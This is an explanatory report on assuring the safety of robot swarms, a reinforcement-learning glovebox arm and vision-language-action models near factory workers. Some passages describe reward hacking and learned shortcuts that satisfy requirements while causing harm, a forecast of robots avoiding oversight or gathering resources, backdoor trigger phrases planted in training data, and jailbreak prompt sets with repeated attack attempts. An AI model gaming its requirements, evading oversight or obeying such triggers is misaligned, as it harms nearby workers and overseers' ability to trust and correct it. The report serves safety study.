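AERoS matches the verification method to the requirement. Physical tests or simulation suit requirements about motor faults, because the movement of a robot with a faulty wheel is hard to describe mathematically. A probabilistic state machine suits the limit on stationary robots. The state machine lists a robot's possible activities, such as searching or avoiding an obstacle, and how likely the robot is to switch from one to another. Engineers can then calculate how long robots are likely to stay still.

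In the deployment stage, the engineers record where they expect real use to differ from the tests. They then try the robots in a controlled storage area, away from emergency routes, with a means of shutting down the whole swarm. The 2023 paper only describes these last stages and leaves a worked example of the full process to future work.

### Five robots and a fire exit

A follow-up study provides part of that example. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested five robots and three carriers in a square arena with 3.7 m sides. Robots were not allowed to enter a 0.85 m by 1.85 m zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time could enter a buffer around it. The team ran 200-second trials: 1,000 in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one and 5 with physical robots.

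The swarm broke the rule at every level. In the model the team built from the simple simulation, a robot was in the exit zone in 14 of 200 time steps. The other averages were:

| Seconds out of 200 | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the exit zone | 46 | 73 |
| More than one robot in the buffer | 11 | 44 |
| One robot in the buffer | 31 | 80 |

The result is less surprising than it looks. The robots wandered at random until they found a carrier, and the tape that marked the zones did not influence them. The exit zone covers 11.5 per cent of the floor. If five robots were spread evenly and independently over the arena, the chance of finding at least one of them in the zone at any moment would be

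1 − (1 − 0.115)⁵ = 0.46

or 92 seconds out of 200. The physical robots spent somewhat less time there, perhaps because they started on the opposite side. So the trial shows that a group-level measure can detect a violation, but this violation was foreseeable. The proposed remedy is a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and a rule that makes robots avoid it.

The gap between simulation and reality is more worrying. Two or more physical robots were in the buffer for four times as long as in the detailed simulation, which ran the same control code. Five trials are too few to tell how large the gap is, and the cameras sometimes lost track of a robot under a carrier, once for almost 23 seconds. But a swarm that only just met its limits in simulation could easily break them with physical robots.

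The team also used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to test about 55 properties of the swarm. One rule was that no robot may ever enter the exit zone, and PRISM found a sequence of events that breaks it at time step 11. But the engineers built the model from averaged simulation data, so PRISM can't reveal a group behaviour that never occurred in the simulations. Even a jam that did occur, in one trial out of 1,000, would almost disappear in the average.

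Abeywickrama and colleagues also compared how often the robots were in each state. In the simple simulation, the robots spent more time avoiding one another than searching for, picking up or delivering carriers. This can lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving out of each other's way without making progress. The limit on stationary robots would not detect this, because the robots are still moving. The researchers plan to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour.

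### Limiting behaviour without predicting it

Under AERoS, engineers choose measures connected with harm, such as collisions, speed, crowding and distance from people, and show that the swarm stays within limits on each one. They don't have to predict what the swarm will do. This applies the principle behind the force limit at the steel bench to a group of robots.

Testing can therefore catch behaviour that nobody imagined. It can reveal a jam whether the cause is a broken wheel, an evolved rule or a neural network, although engineers would have to repeat the tests whenever the controllers changed.

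A harmful pattern that changes none of the measures would go undetected. Suppose the robots form a moving line across the aisle to the exit, just outside the buffer. They move at 0.2 m/s, never touch and never stop for as long as 10 seconds, and there are fewer than four objects per square metre. While no people are in the aisle, the swarm satisfies every limit in the table. When the alarm sounds, a crowd has to cross a moving line of knee-high obstacles. An engineer who thought of this could require a clear width in every aisle.

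The measures engineers think of depend partly on who the engineers are. Winter and colleagues took 24 patterns of failure from a framework based on a fatal self-driving car crash in 2018 and wrote a cloakroom scenario for each. In one, visitors don't queue where the designers expected. In another, a lone operator misses a warning after nine hours on duty. This method helps engineers think of more measures, but Winter and colleagues acknowledge that all the engineers involved were able-bodied. They were also unsure whether a robot that stops 2 m away is close enough for a visitor with impaired sight.

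Group-level limits also differ from a safety filter because nothing in AERoS enforces them during operation. A robot can check its own speed, but it can't calculate what share of the swarm is stationary because it has data only from robots within 5 m. In the 2024 trial, cameras outside the swarm made the measurements. A cloakroom could install similar cameras to detect when a limit is broken. But stopping every robot, the usual safe state, would leave a jam in place, so a swarm that blocks an exit has to clear the way before it stops.

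### Standards for single robots

Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that existing standards, including ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for service robots, assure the safety of individual robots but do not cover safety properties that emerge in a swarm. Winter and colleagues add that standards tend to require fixed and predictable behaviour.

The argument is slightly too strong for industrial cells, because ISO 10218 requires the integrator to assess the whole application, which can contain several robots. But such a cell has a known layout and a fixed number of robots with assigned tasks, and a swarm has none of these. The argument holds well for the cloakroom, where 20 robots could block a fire exit even if each had passed every test of weight, speed and contact force.

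### Swarms outside the laboratory

In early 2025, Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial swarm in use. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on robot swarms and related systems. It found outdoor experiments in only 8 per cent, and outdoor swarms of more than three drones in 1 per cent.

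Their own system checks for collisions during flight. Each drone calculates a box that should contain every position it could reach in the next four seconds, given its speed and the error in its GPS position. It broadcasts the box to the other drones, and a drone takes avoiding action if a box it receives overlaps its own. Calculating for longer gives a tighter box and fewer false alarms. In one example, two boxes overlapped after a millisecond of calculation but not after 50 milliseconds.

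The team flew eight drones together six times, as part of 140 individual flights, and the drones avoided all collisions. A complete check took about half a second, most of it spent broadcasting. If broadcasting time grew in proportion to the number of drones, 80 drones would need three to five seconds, about as long as the forecast.

Like a safety filter, the check could also protect drones with learned controllers. But the forecast assumes that each drone roughly keeps its current velocity, and a drone that swerved suddenly could leave its box before the next broadcast. The check also covers only collisions, so it would not prevent eight drones from hovering in front of the same exit at safe distances from one another.

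Other researchers try to stop faults from spreading. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) finds that failed robots can badly obstruct a swarm, and proposes predicting failures early enough for a robot to drive itself to a safe area. The further away that area is, the sooner the robot has to leave. This would work for a motor that wears out gradually, but not for one that fails without warning.

Faults that come and go are harder to handle. According to *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), most methods address permanent faults, often by treating a robot as broken if it doesn't answer a message in time. A radio that keeps cutting out for a second might never trigger such a time-out, yet still cause neighbouring robots to misjudge the robot's position. The fault requirements in AERoS cover complete loss of communication and motor faults in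 half the wheels, but not this case.

In the University of York's *Staff Spotlight Dr Calum Imrie* (2026), Imrie, who researches the assurance of robots, says that no existing method predicts what behaviour will emerge from a group of robots, or from the components of one robot, such as an AI controller. He is interested in techniques that measure how much emergence a system shows. These could run after deployment and prompt an investigation when the value changes. Such a measure might respond to the procession in the aisle before anyone had listed it. It would not show whether the new pattern was dangerous, and false alarms seem likely because the swarm's normal behaviour is also emergent.

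Any such monitor needs data from the whole swarm. Hauert (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*, argues that swarms should stop relying only on local communication and also exchange information globally or nearly so. This would make group-level limits measurable during operation, but a network failure could then affect every robot at once.

Someone also has to act on the warnings. Winfield and colleagues recommend recording what each robot senses and does, investigating near misses as well as accidents, and giving an oversight board the power to change how the swarm operates. They found no work on investigating swarm accidents specifically.

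Experience with smaller fleets suggests that operators could be a bottleneck. In *Lessons learned*, Mitchell, Baniqued and colleagues (2023) had one person coordinate a mixed fleet of robots at a mock nuclear site through a digital twin. Because of poor wireless connections, the twin received the inspection data only after the mission. They also reviewed an underground search competition in which robots sometimes reported finds 13 times a minute and overwhelmed their single operator. AERoS assigns 5 to 20 robots to each trained person and allows fewer than five robots to request help at once. A swarm of 200 robots would therefore need at least ten operators, who would have to coordinate if a jam spread from one operator's robots to another's.

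## A learning robot arm in a nuclear glovebox

In 2024 and 2025, a team at the University of York applied AMLAS, the York guidance behind AERoS, to a robot arm that learns by trial and error to clear out contaminated gloveboxes at nuclear sites. The project was called AID, short for "Assuring the safe use of AI-enabled autonomy in nuclear Decommissioning". It shows what goes into an assurance case for a controller whose rules nobody wrote.

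### A box the arm must not break

A glovebox is a sealed container with gloves built into its walls, so that workers can handle radioactive material without touching it. Robot arms already work in some gloveboxes. Sellafield Ltd's *RrOBO world first demonstrates the future of nuclear clean up* describes arms that an operator controls remotely, whereas the AID arm would identify, pick up and move objects by itself.

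The glovebox separates people from the robot arm, as a fence does around a traditional robot cell, but the arm works right beside it and could break it. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) lists the possible injuries for a similar glovebox as cuts, indirect exposure to radiation during the work, and direct exposure if the whole system fails. Keeping the box intact therefore matters more here than limiting contact force.

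The test rig described in *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) has a UR16e industrial arm with a two-finger gripper, and a depth camera on each side of the workspace. The team 3D-printed imitation fuel pellets and put up a makeshift glass wall to create visual problems for the cameras. They also built a copy of the rig in the Gazebo simulator, because reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than a physical arm can make in a reasonable time.

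### Failures, requirements and assumptions

The team began with a functional failure analysis. They went through the arm's functions and operating modes, asked how each function could fail, and graded the severity of the effects. The University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025) explains that the team then used the results in a hazard and operability study of the learned component, following SHARD, a version of the method for software. Such a study might show, for example, that a pellet released too early could land outside its container and spread contamination.

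The two studies led to a set of top-level safety requirements. The arm must classify objects correctly and put them in the right place, handle them safely, complete its task reliably, keep the glovebox intact and preserve the arrangement of things inside it. The team linked each requirement to one or more grades of severity.

These requirements assume, among other things, that somebody has already disentangled the objects. The analysis doesn't cover cases such as a cable looped around a can, where lifting the can might drag a tool into the window.

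The team also assumed that nobody corrects the arm by hand, that it uses no sensors outside the system, and that the autonomous system is solely responsible for safety. The analysts therefore had to consider everything that could go wrong, but the requirements are also harder to meet than they would be in an installation with a separate safety function.

### What the system believes and what is true

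AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its companion, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole machine. According to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), SACE is an eight-stage method for operating domains that are complex but known. Engineers describe the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, define a safe way of operating and derive requirements from it. They then assure the design, manage failures, plan for operation outside the intended context and verify the system.

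Mulvana and colleagues applied SACE to a real glovebox with two collaborative arms and to a hypothetical AI layer that would choose their actions. UKAEA (2024), the UK's atomic energy authority, describes the work as the first safety case of its kind for an autonomous glovebox.

The most distinctive step is the decision analysis. Analysts list the points at which the system makes a decision and the options it has at each one. They then compare what the system believes with what is true. One of the team's scenarios concerns an arm that carries an object while the frame that holds the arm is in its path:

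| | Path is clear | Frame is in the path |
|---|---|---|
| System believes the path is clear and continues | Safe | The arm hits the frame and may breach the box |
| System believes the path is blocked and stops | Unnecessary delay | Safe |

A moving arm must therefore keep a safe distance from the frame. In another scenario, the arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached, which could damage the object or contaminate the tool, so the requirement is to check the tool before grasping.

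This analysis can deal with some unknown behaviour because it doesn't depend on why the system's belief is wrong, which could be due to glare, an unfamiliar object or a quirk of training. But the analysts still have to list the possible actions, and a learned controller might do something not on the list, such as push the object instead of lifting it.

SACE also gives no guidance on how to check that analysts have considered every relevant environmental condition. Mulvana and colleagues relied on peer review. They had finished only the first two stages in full, and cut the scope to four tasks because the complete set would have taken too long. They expect a safety case for the AI to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance, at least at first.

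They also found many cases where pre-programmed behaviour could easily replace an autonomous decision. This may be their most useful finding, since each replacement removes one way the learned controller could behave unexpectedly.

### A reward in place of a data set

AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements and has six stages, each of which produces part of the safety argument for the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer and stays fixed after training. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) explains that representative data sets replace the detailed specifications used for ordinary software. Reinforcement learning has no such data set, because the controller generates its own experience in a simulator and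 a reward function scores its performance.

In June 2025, Imrie and Stefanakos promised a fuller application of AMLAS within months. The adapted method followed in July, when Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, set out these changes:

| Stage | Original AMLAS | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide which system requirements the component must meet | No change |
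| Safety requirements | Translate them into limits on the component's output | Set limits on whole sequences of actions |
| Data management | Specify and collect data for training, testing and verification | Write plans for training, internal tests and verification, including the choice of simulator |
| Model learning | Train the model, test it and record the design choices | Also record the reward function and any penalties |
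| Verification | Have an independent team check the model with data the developers haven't seen | Have that team check it with tests the developers haven't seen, including tests for reward hacking |
| Deployment | Test the component in the system and log its errors | Log the sequence of states that led to each error |

The most important change is to the requirements. For a network that detects pedestrians, an engineer can limit the error of each output, for instance by allowing the box drawn around a person to be at most 10 per cent too large. But a single movement of an arm can rarely be judged by itself. Moving towards the window is fine if the arm then turns away, so the requirement has to cover the whole sequence of movements.

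The four qualities AMLAS requires of data now apply to the simulator and the training plan. Accuracy means the physics matches reality, so a simulated pellet must roll and slip like a real one. Completeness means the simulator covers the operating domain. Relevance means the simulated camera images resemble those from the installed cameras. Balance means training includes rare situations often enough.

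### A vehicle that struggled near an obstacle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery vehicle instead of the glovebox arm, for which the team does not seem to have published a complete case. The vehicle has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in zones that could damage its load. At each step it earns

R = β(D₍ₜ₋₁₎ − D₍ₜ₎) − c

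D is the distance to the goal, β is a constant, and the penalty c is 0.1 in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. A development team trained the vehicle and found that it met the requirements. A separate verification team then ran its own tests:

| | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
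| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed to meet two requirements when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the planning stage. The developers' random tests had hidden this weakness, which is a good argument for an independent team.

The passes don't establish that the vehicle meets its requirements. A success rate of 60.8 per cent in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate between about 56 and 65 per cent, so the vehicle may not meet the 60 per cent requirement even with random starts. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the team compared it with an average. If the vehicle spent no steps in the zones in half the missions and 31 steps there in the other half, the average would be 15.5, but half the missions would break the limit. The reward doesn't include this limit either, because it deducts the same 0.1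 for the 21st step as for the first.

The published formulas also contain mistakes. The penalties have a minus sign, so subtracting them would reward collisions, and the conditions for the model checker swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The results suggest that the software used the intended versions, but an assessor who has only the documents would be checking a different system from the one the team tested.

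Imrie and colleagues give their own example of a shortcut that the requirements would miss. The vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. It would still reach the goal, avoid the obstacle and stay out of the zones. Tests with a real load at the deployment stage might reveal the problem if somebody checked the load's condition afterwards.

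In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) also say that safety cases for these components are challenging to construct, and they propose their own framework.

### One branch of the argument

AMLAS arguments use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to the evidence for them. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. The argument then splits into a part about development and a part about deployment. For the glovebox arm, one branch might look like this, with invented figures:

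| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The arm does not breach the box while it sorts disentangled objects |
| Assumption | The hazard analysis has found every way in which the arm could breach the box |
| Strategy | Argue about each of these ways separately |
| Claim about one of them | The arm comes within 50 mm of the frame on fewer than one movement in 1,000 |
| Claim about development | In simulation, it comes within 62 mm on fewer than one movement in 1,000 |
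| Evidence | 3,000 independent simulated movements, none closer than 62 mm |
| Claim about deployment | The real arm is at most 12 mm from where the simulator predicts |
| Evidence | Measurements on the real arm |

The extra 12 mm in the simulation allows for the difference between the simulator and the real arm. With no failures in 3,000 movements, the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

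An assessor can challenge each line, for example by asking whether the simulated movements were too similar to one another or whether the team took its measurements with an empty gripper. Being open to such challenges is the main advantage of an assurance case over a pile of test reports.

This branch of the diagram contains no evidence for the assumption. AMLAS leaves that evidence to the safety case for the whole system, and in theirs Mulvana and colleagues relied on peer review. If the arm could also breach the glovebox by throwing a can at the window, and nobody had thought of it, the diagram would still look complete without a branch for that hazard.

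### A guard that ignores the controller

The alternative is to make as few claims as possible about the learned controller. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) gives an example safety case for an imaginary robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. The hazard is a collision with the pond's structure or contents, and the paper offers two ways to control it.

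One is a ring of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it presses a switch that opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. Anderson and Dennis call this relatively crude, because a cleverer robot could steer away, but they are reasonably certain that it could be used now. It is so simple that one can say exactly what it will do and how often it will fail.

The other is a controller with explicit rules that steers around an obstacle if either a trained image classifier or a separate conventional sensor detects it. If the sensor missed one obstacle in 1,000, the classifier missed one in ten, and the misses were independent, both would miss one obstacle in 10,000. But Anderson and Dennis don't consider it feasible to make a safety claim for the classifier, so the safety case can rely only on the sensor's rate of one in 1,000. A program can check the rules exhaustively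 against the required properties. According to Anderson and Dennis, the method exists but suitable programming languages and tools do not.

Taylor and Benjumea use the same division for a wheeled inspection robot in *Nuclear Inspection Case Study*. An ordinary control system drives the robot, and a separate rule-based system takes over when a safety property is at risk, brings the robot to a safe state and keeps it there. Citing the UK regulator's principles, they require the safety system to be physically separate and independent, with enough redundancy to stay reliable.

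Separating the guard from the controller appeals to nuclear regulators because British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and to justify the result. If the two share no sensors, computer or power switch, a single fault is much less likely to disable both. The evidence for the guard also remains valid when engineers retrain the controller.

In a glovebox, separate position sensors could cut the arm's power before it reached the window. Stopping the arm is usually safe there, as long as the gripper holds its load without power. This guard would stop an arm that swung toward the window even if nobody understood why it did so, but it would not detect a pellet placed in the wrong container.

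The controller's behaviour still affects how much protection a guard gives. Suppose the guard fails on one demand in 1,000. It can be expected to fail about once in 20 years if the controller sends the arm towards the window once a week, but two or three times a year if the controller does so ten times a day on 250 working days. Anderson and Dennis therefore want at least a small claim for the controller too. They add that frequent demands wear out the guard and tempt operators to disable it.

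### What the regulator considers unsolved

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has tried out AI applications with industry in a regulatory sandbox, where companies can discuss a design before applying for permission. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers two applications, one for inspecting welds and one for characterising and sorting nuclear waste. Each used supervised learning for a single task and did not learn after training. The paper found no fundamental conflict between the proposed designs and existing regulation, but it is not a formal regulatory position. It does not cover an arm trained by reinforcement learning.

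ONR reports that research has so far been "unable to identify suitable ways to assure safety and security" for AI whose failure would have serious consequences. ONR is more optimistic about systems that combine AI with other technology, and sees signs that a suitable architecture may make some of them safe enough.

In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned, the safety consultancy Adelard points out that such systems lack a specification of expected behaviour and make decisions opaquely. Both problems make hazard analysis very difficult and limit what testing can achieve. Adelard considers systems that keep learning in use infeasible to assure in most cases, because engineers would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe.

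One of ONR's examples resembles the glovebox task. Workers now sort certain waste items by eye and confirm the result with a gamma detector. They have sent none to the wrong place. A trained vision system would replace the visual check. It detects about 80 per cent of the items, and a conventional gamma detector would verify the ones it identifies. The detector could correct a false identification. But if it checks only the items that the vision system picks out, it can't catch the 20 per cent that the system misses, and the safety case would have to cover what happens to them.

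The AID team also held a workshop with industry, academics and regulators. Participants agreed that progress would need coordinated work across the sector, and were interested in end-to-end demonstrators. A demonstrator for the glovebox would have to link the hazard analysis, the trained controller, the safety system and the evidence from use in a single case.

### Evidence about behaviour nobody has seen

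An assurance case can draw on analysis, which covers behaviour that somebody has thought of, and on tests and experience in use, which cover behaviour that has occurred. It has no evidence to cite about behaviour that nobody has thought of and that has never occurred. On this view, an assurance case can record the limits of engineers' knowledge but can't add to that knowledge.

The argument is sound for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't always apply to preventing harm. Tests of a guard that cuts the arm's power are evidence about every movement that would trigger the guard, including movements nobody has seen. A safety case can use this evidence to claim that the arm won't reach the window, without predicting what the controller will do.

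The argument does apply to harms that no guard measures. Suppose the arm learns to slide pellets across the floor of the box instead of lifting them, much as the simulated arm in *SimpleVLA-RL* learned to push a can. Every pellet reaches the right container and the arm never leaves its permitted space. But the sliding slowly grinds radioactive dust off the pellets, and the dust makes any later leak or torn glove much more dangerous. This would violate the requirement for safe handling, but the arm would still pass a test that checks only where each pellet ends up.

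Supporters of assurance cases can reply that engineers should restrict the operating domain and monitor the arm in use, so that the remaining doubt is at least explicit. A glovebox suits this approach because its operators control the pressure, humidity and lighting. Mulvana and colleagues found that this left few environmental conditions that could endanger anyone. Limiting the radioactive material in the box would also limit the worst possible release, whatever the arm did. But restricting the domain does not limit what the controller does in the situations it still meets.

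Monitoring can reveal some of the rest. ONR suggests strict controls during early operation, which the operator can relax as evidence accumulates. If people checked the first 3,000 placements and found no mistakes, they could again claim only that the error rate was below one in 1,000. At 20,000 objects a year, that would still allow up to 20 misplaced objects a year. The claim would also hold only while the waste stayed similar.

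A monitor must also measure the right thing. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates AI as riskier if its failures are hard to detect, for instance because a wrong output looks plausible. Such failures can go unnoticed until they affect other systems. A dust sensor might reveal the sliding pellets after a few weeks, but a camera that confirms each placement would not. Monitoring comes too late if the first sign of a new behaviour is a broken glovebox window.

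Stating the doubt explicitly helps a regulator decide whether to accept it, but does not reduce it. Adelard notes that it may be very difficult to estimate how likely a system is to fail on inputs unlike its training data, so the safety case may not include a figure. The decision then depends mostly on how bad a failure could be. Mulvana and colleagues' glovebox is designed for low-activity samples, so a regulator could reasonably accept some unexplained behaviour there. If a glovebox failure could contaminate a room full of people, the same doubt would be a good reason to keep the arm under remote control.

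## General-purpose AI models controlling robots near workers

The glovebox arm did one kind of work, and a sealed wall separated it from people. Developers are now training single models for hundreds of tasks and trying them in factories where people work. Many of these are vision-language-action models, like the one that learned to push a can instead of grasping it. A worker could tell a robot running such a model to stack plates today and sweep up metal filings tomorrow, without anyone reprogramming it. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) classes vision-language-action models as robotic foundation models, which engineers can adapt to new tasks and new robots with little effort.

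### From camera image to motion

The neural network inside such a model needs pictures and words in the same form, so an image encoder cuts each camera picture into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. OpenVLA, a well-known open model, combines two encoders, according to *Physical AI*. One was trained on pictures paired with text, which helps link a patch to a word such as "plate". The other was trained on pictures alone and keeps more spatial detail, such as where the plate's edge is.

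The instruction becomes lists of numbers too, and a large network, usually adapted from a language model, processes everything together. Its output has to be a movement instead of a sentence. In one common scheme, seven numbers describe each small movement: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Developers divide the range of each number into 256 steps, and the network chooses the steps one after another, much as a language model chooses words. For an image o and an instruction l, the probability of a movement a₁ … a₇ is

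p(a₁ … a₇ | o, l) = p(a₁ | o, l) × p(a₂ | o, l, a₁) × … × p(a₇ | o, l, a₁ … a₆)

A conventional controller converts the chosen movement into motor commands, the arm moves, the cameras take new pictures and the cycle starts again.

Large networks are slow, so some models produce a longer stretch of movement at once. Suppose the network needs 0.2 s to process a picture and the arm then moves for 0.5 s. By the end of the movement the picture is 0.7 s old, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s may have come 1.12 m closer. Even a current picture can show a plate's shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain, and a closed gripper may not have a secure grasp. At the steel bench, the model might release a plate because the worker appears to have a firm grip on it.

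The engineers of the welding cell could describe it with a manageable set of states because their program had only a handful of activities, such as fetching a workpiece and welding it. A vision-language-action model has no such activities to copy into a table. The same network weights produce every behaviour, and a differently worded instruction, a new object or a change of light can change the behaviour. The model outputs seven numbers with 256 steps each, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁶ different movements in every cycle, but that number isn't what makes listing impossible, since a hand-written program can also send an arm to countless positions.

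Kube and colleagues see emergent behaviour as a distinguishing feature of foundation models, meaning that the models show abilities well beyond their training data and their designers' intentions. Developers want such abilities, so an assurance case for a foundation model, like one for a robot swarm, can rule out only harmful emergent behaviour.

### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable so far. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes the factory trial that accompanied the release. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 worked on active Mercedes-Benz lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed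 them and put them into sorted containers. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Together they achieved a success rate of 96 per cent.

DeepMind has not disclosed how many attempts this success rate covers, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could be from about 80 to nearly 100 per cent. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the true rate would be between about 95 and 97 per cent.

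A success rate measures how often a robot completes its task, not how safely it works. A robot can put a bracket in the right container after swinging it past a worker's face, and it can fail harmlessly by closing its gripper on air. In the HARP-Bench simulations, the learned controller that completed the most tasks also collided with the person most often.

Failures affect safety indirectly. If the robot handled one bracket a minute, a failure rate of 4 per cent would mean about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift. Each could bring a worker within the robot's reach to pick up a part or clear a jam. A higher success rate would reduce these visits, but an assessor could not learn from it what the robot does during one.

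### 324 models and 149 criteria

Kube and colleagues asked how close such models are to industrial use. From 125 publications on industrial robotics, they drew eleven themes, such as safety, precision and cost. They then examined each theme from 47 angles, including fault recovery and supervision, and condensed the results into 149 criteria. The criteria cover the model as well as the software and documentation around it.

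A language model, GPT-5.1, then checked the publications on 324 robot models. It processed one publication and one criterion at a time, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. It had to answer "no" unless the text clearly supported a "yes". This produced 48,276 decisions in just over five days.

| Theme | Models that meet at least one criterion | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
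| Adaptability | 75.6% | 8.9% |
| Benchmarking | 75.3% | 9.9% |
| Data requirements | 70.7% | 9.7% |
| Explainability and trust | 21.9% | 1.7% |
| Sensors and perception | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| Robustness and reliability | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Precision | 16.7% | 1.4% |
| Cost and integration | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| Interaction with people | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 3.4% | 0.3% |

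Safety ranks last on both measures. Only 11 of the 324 models meet any safety criterion. About 81 per cent of the publications contain something relevant to the criterion of reacting to danger in real time, but only one model meets it. The highest-scoring model overall, the older Gemini Robotics 1.5, meets 18 of the 149 criteria, only one of which concerns safety.

To check the method, an expert rated three of the models by hand. The language model's ratings matched 96.6 per cent of the expert's 447 decisions, but agreement was likely to be high because nearly all the answers were "no". The expert found 31 criteria met. The language model missed seven of these and marked eight others as met. Only one of the 31 was a safety criterion, so the check is weak evidence that the language model rates safety accurately.

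Kube and colleagues also report that 22 per cent of a top-50 group meet at least one safety criterion. That is 11 models, the same number that do so in the whole collection, so the group probably consists of the 50 best models for each theme separately. The figure therefore doesn't show that more capable models are safer.

The assessment measures what researchers have published rather than how safely their robots run, so it would miss an excellent emergency stop that a paper did not describe. The total score also gives every criterion the same weight, so good documentation counts as much as a timely stop. The assessment does show that a factory could not build an assurance case from these publications. Kube and colleagues conclude that industry needs layered systems, in which engineers can test planning, movement, verification and safety checks independently.

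### Harm that depends on meaning

The layers would still need a definition of what counts as dangerous. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha and colleagues argue that collision and force are only some of the hazards once a robot accepts open-ended instructions. They rank hazards by how much they depend on context and how long the harm takes to appear. An arm that strikes a hand does harm at once, in almost any context. Switching off a building's electricity is safe during planned maintenance and dangerous at other times. If a robot loosens a container's lid, the harm may not occur until it picks up the container by its top an hour later, so the robot needs a record of its earlier actions.

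Instructions also leave out what people take for granted. Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, though both clean well. In a workshop, a robot told to "clear the bench" could endanger workers without touching them, by putting a can of solvent beside the welder.

Other hazards come from a mismatch between a robot's plan and its movements. Some models write out a plan before they act, which engineers can inspect. But Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot can carry out a sound plan badly, for example by crushing a bag of crisps that it sensibly decided to pick up. A logged plan to "hand over the plate carefully" is therefore poor evidence that the plate's sharp edge faces away from the worker.

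They also expect that robots may develop a worrying kind of emergent behaviour, pursuing goals that nobody trained them to pursue, such as avoiding oversight or gathering resources, because these help with the assigned task. The evidence they cite comes from language models and other software agents, so this remains a forecast for robots. Deliberate attacks are a more immediate concern. An attacker could plant a trigger phrase in the training data that suppresses safe behaviour, or remove a warning sign from a camera image as it is sent to a model on a remote server.

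Sinha and colleagues conclude that engineers can't add safety after building a capable robot. They want it built into the training data, the model's design, the checks during operation and the hardware. Current data sets mostly contain successful demonstrations, which give a robot little experience of how things go wrong, but recording dangerous situations could put people at risk. Hardware also limits safety, because a robot that can't smell won't notice spoiled milk or, in a workshop, leaking solvent.

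An integrator can answer part of this argument by keeping the operating domain small. Some objects are dangerous as a pair, such as bleach and ammonia, so an analyst has to review pairs. Ten objects form 45 pairs, which would take 45 minutes to review at one a minute. A thousand objects form 499,500, which would take about four working years at the same pace. The bracket robot handles one kind of part, so listing its hazards is still feasible. But each restriction gives up some of the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive, and a warehouse or a hospital can't restrict the objects nearly as tightly.

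### Requests that hide a danger

Developers can test whether a model recognises a harmful request. With Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous instructions as ordinary ones across dozens of situation types. 凤凰网 reports that the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2.

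This is a large improvement, but the result belongs to Argon and not to the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz. An attacker can also keep trying. If every new attempt had an independent chance of 0.5 per cent, 200 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.63

Attempts are unlikely to be independent in practice, and a system that locked users out after a few refusals would prevent most of them. The test also needs a matching set of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless.

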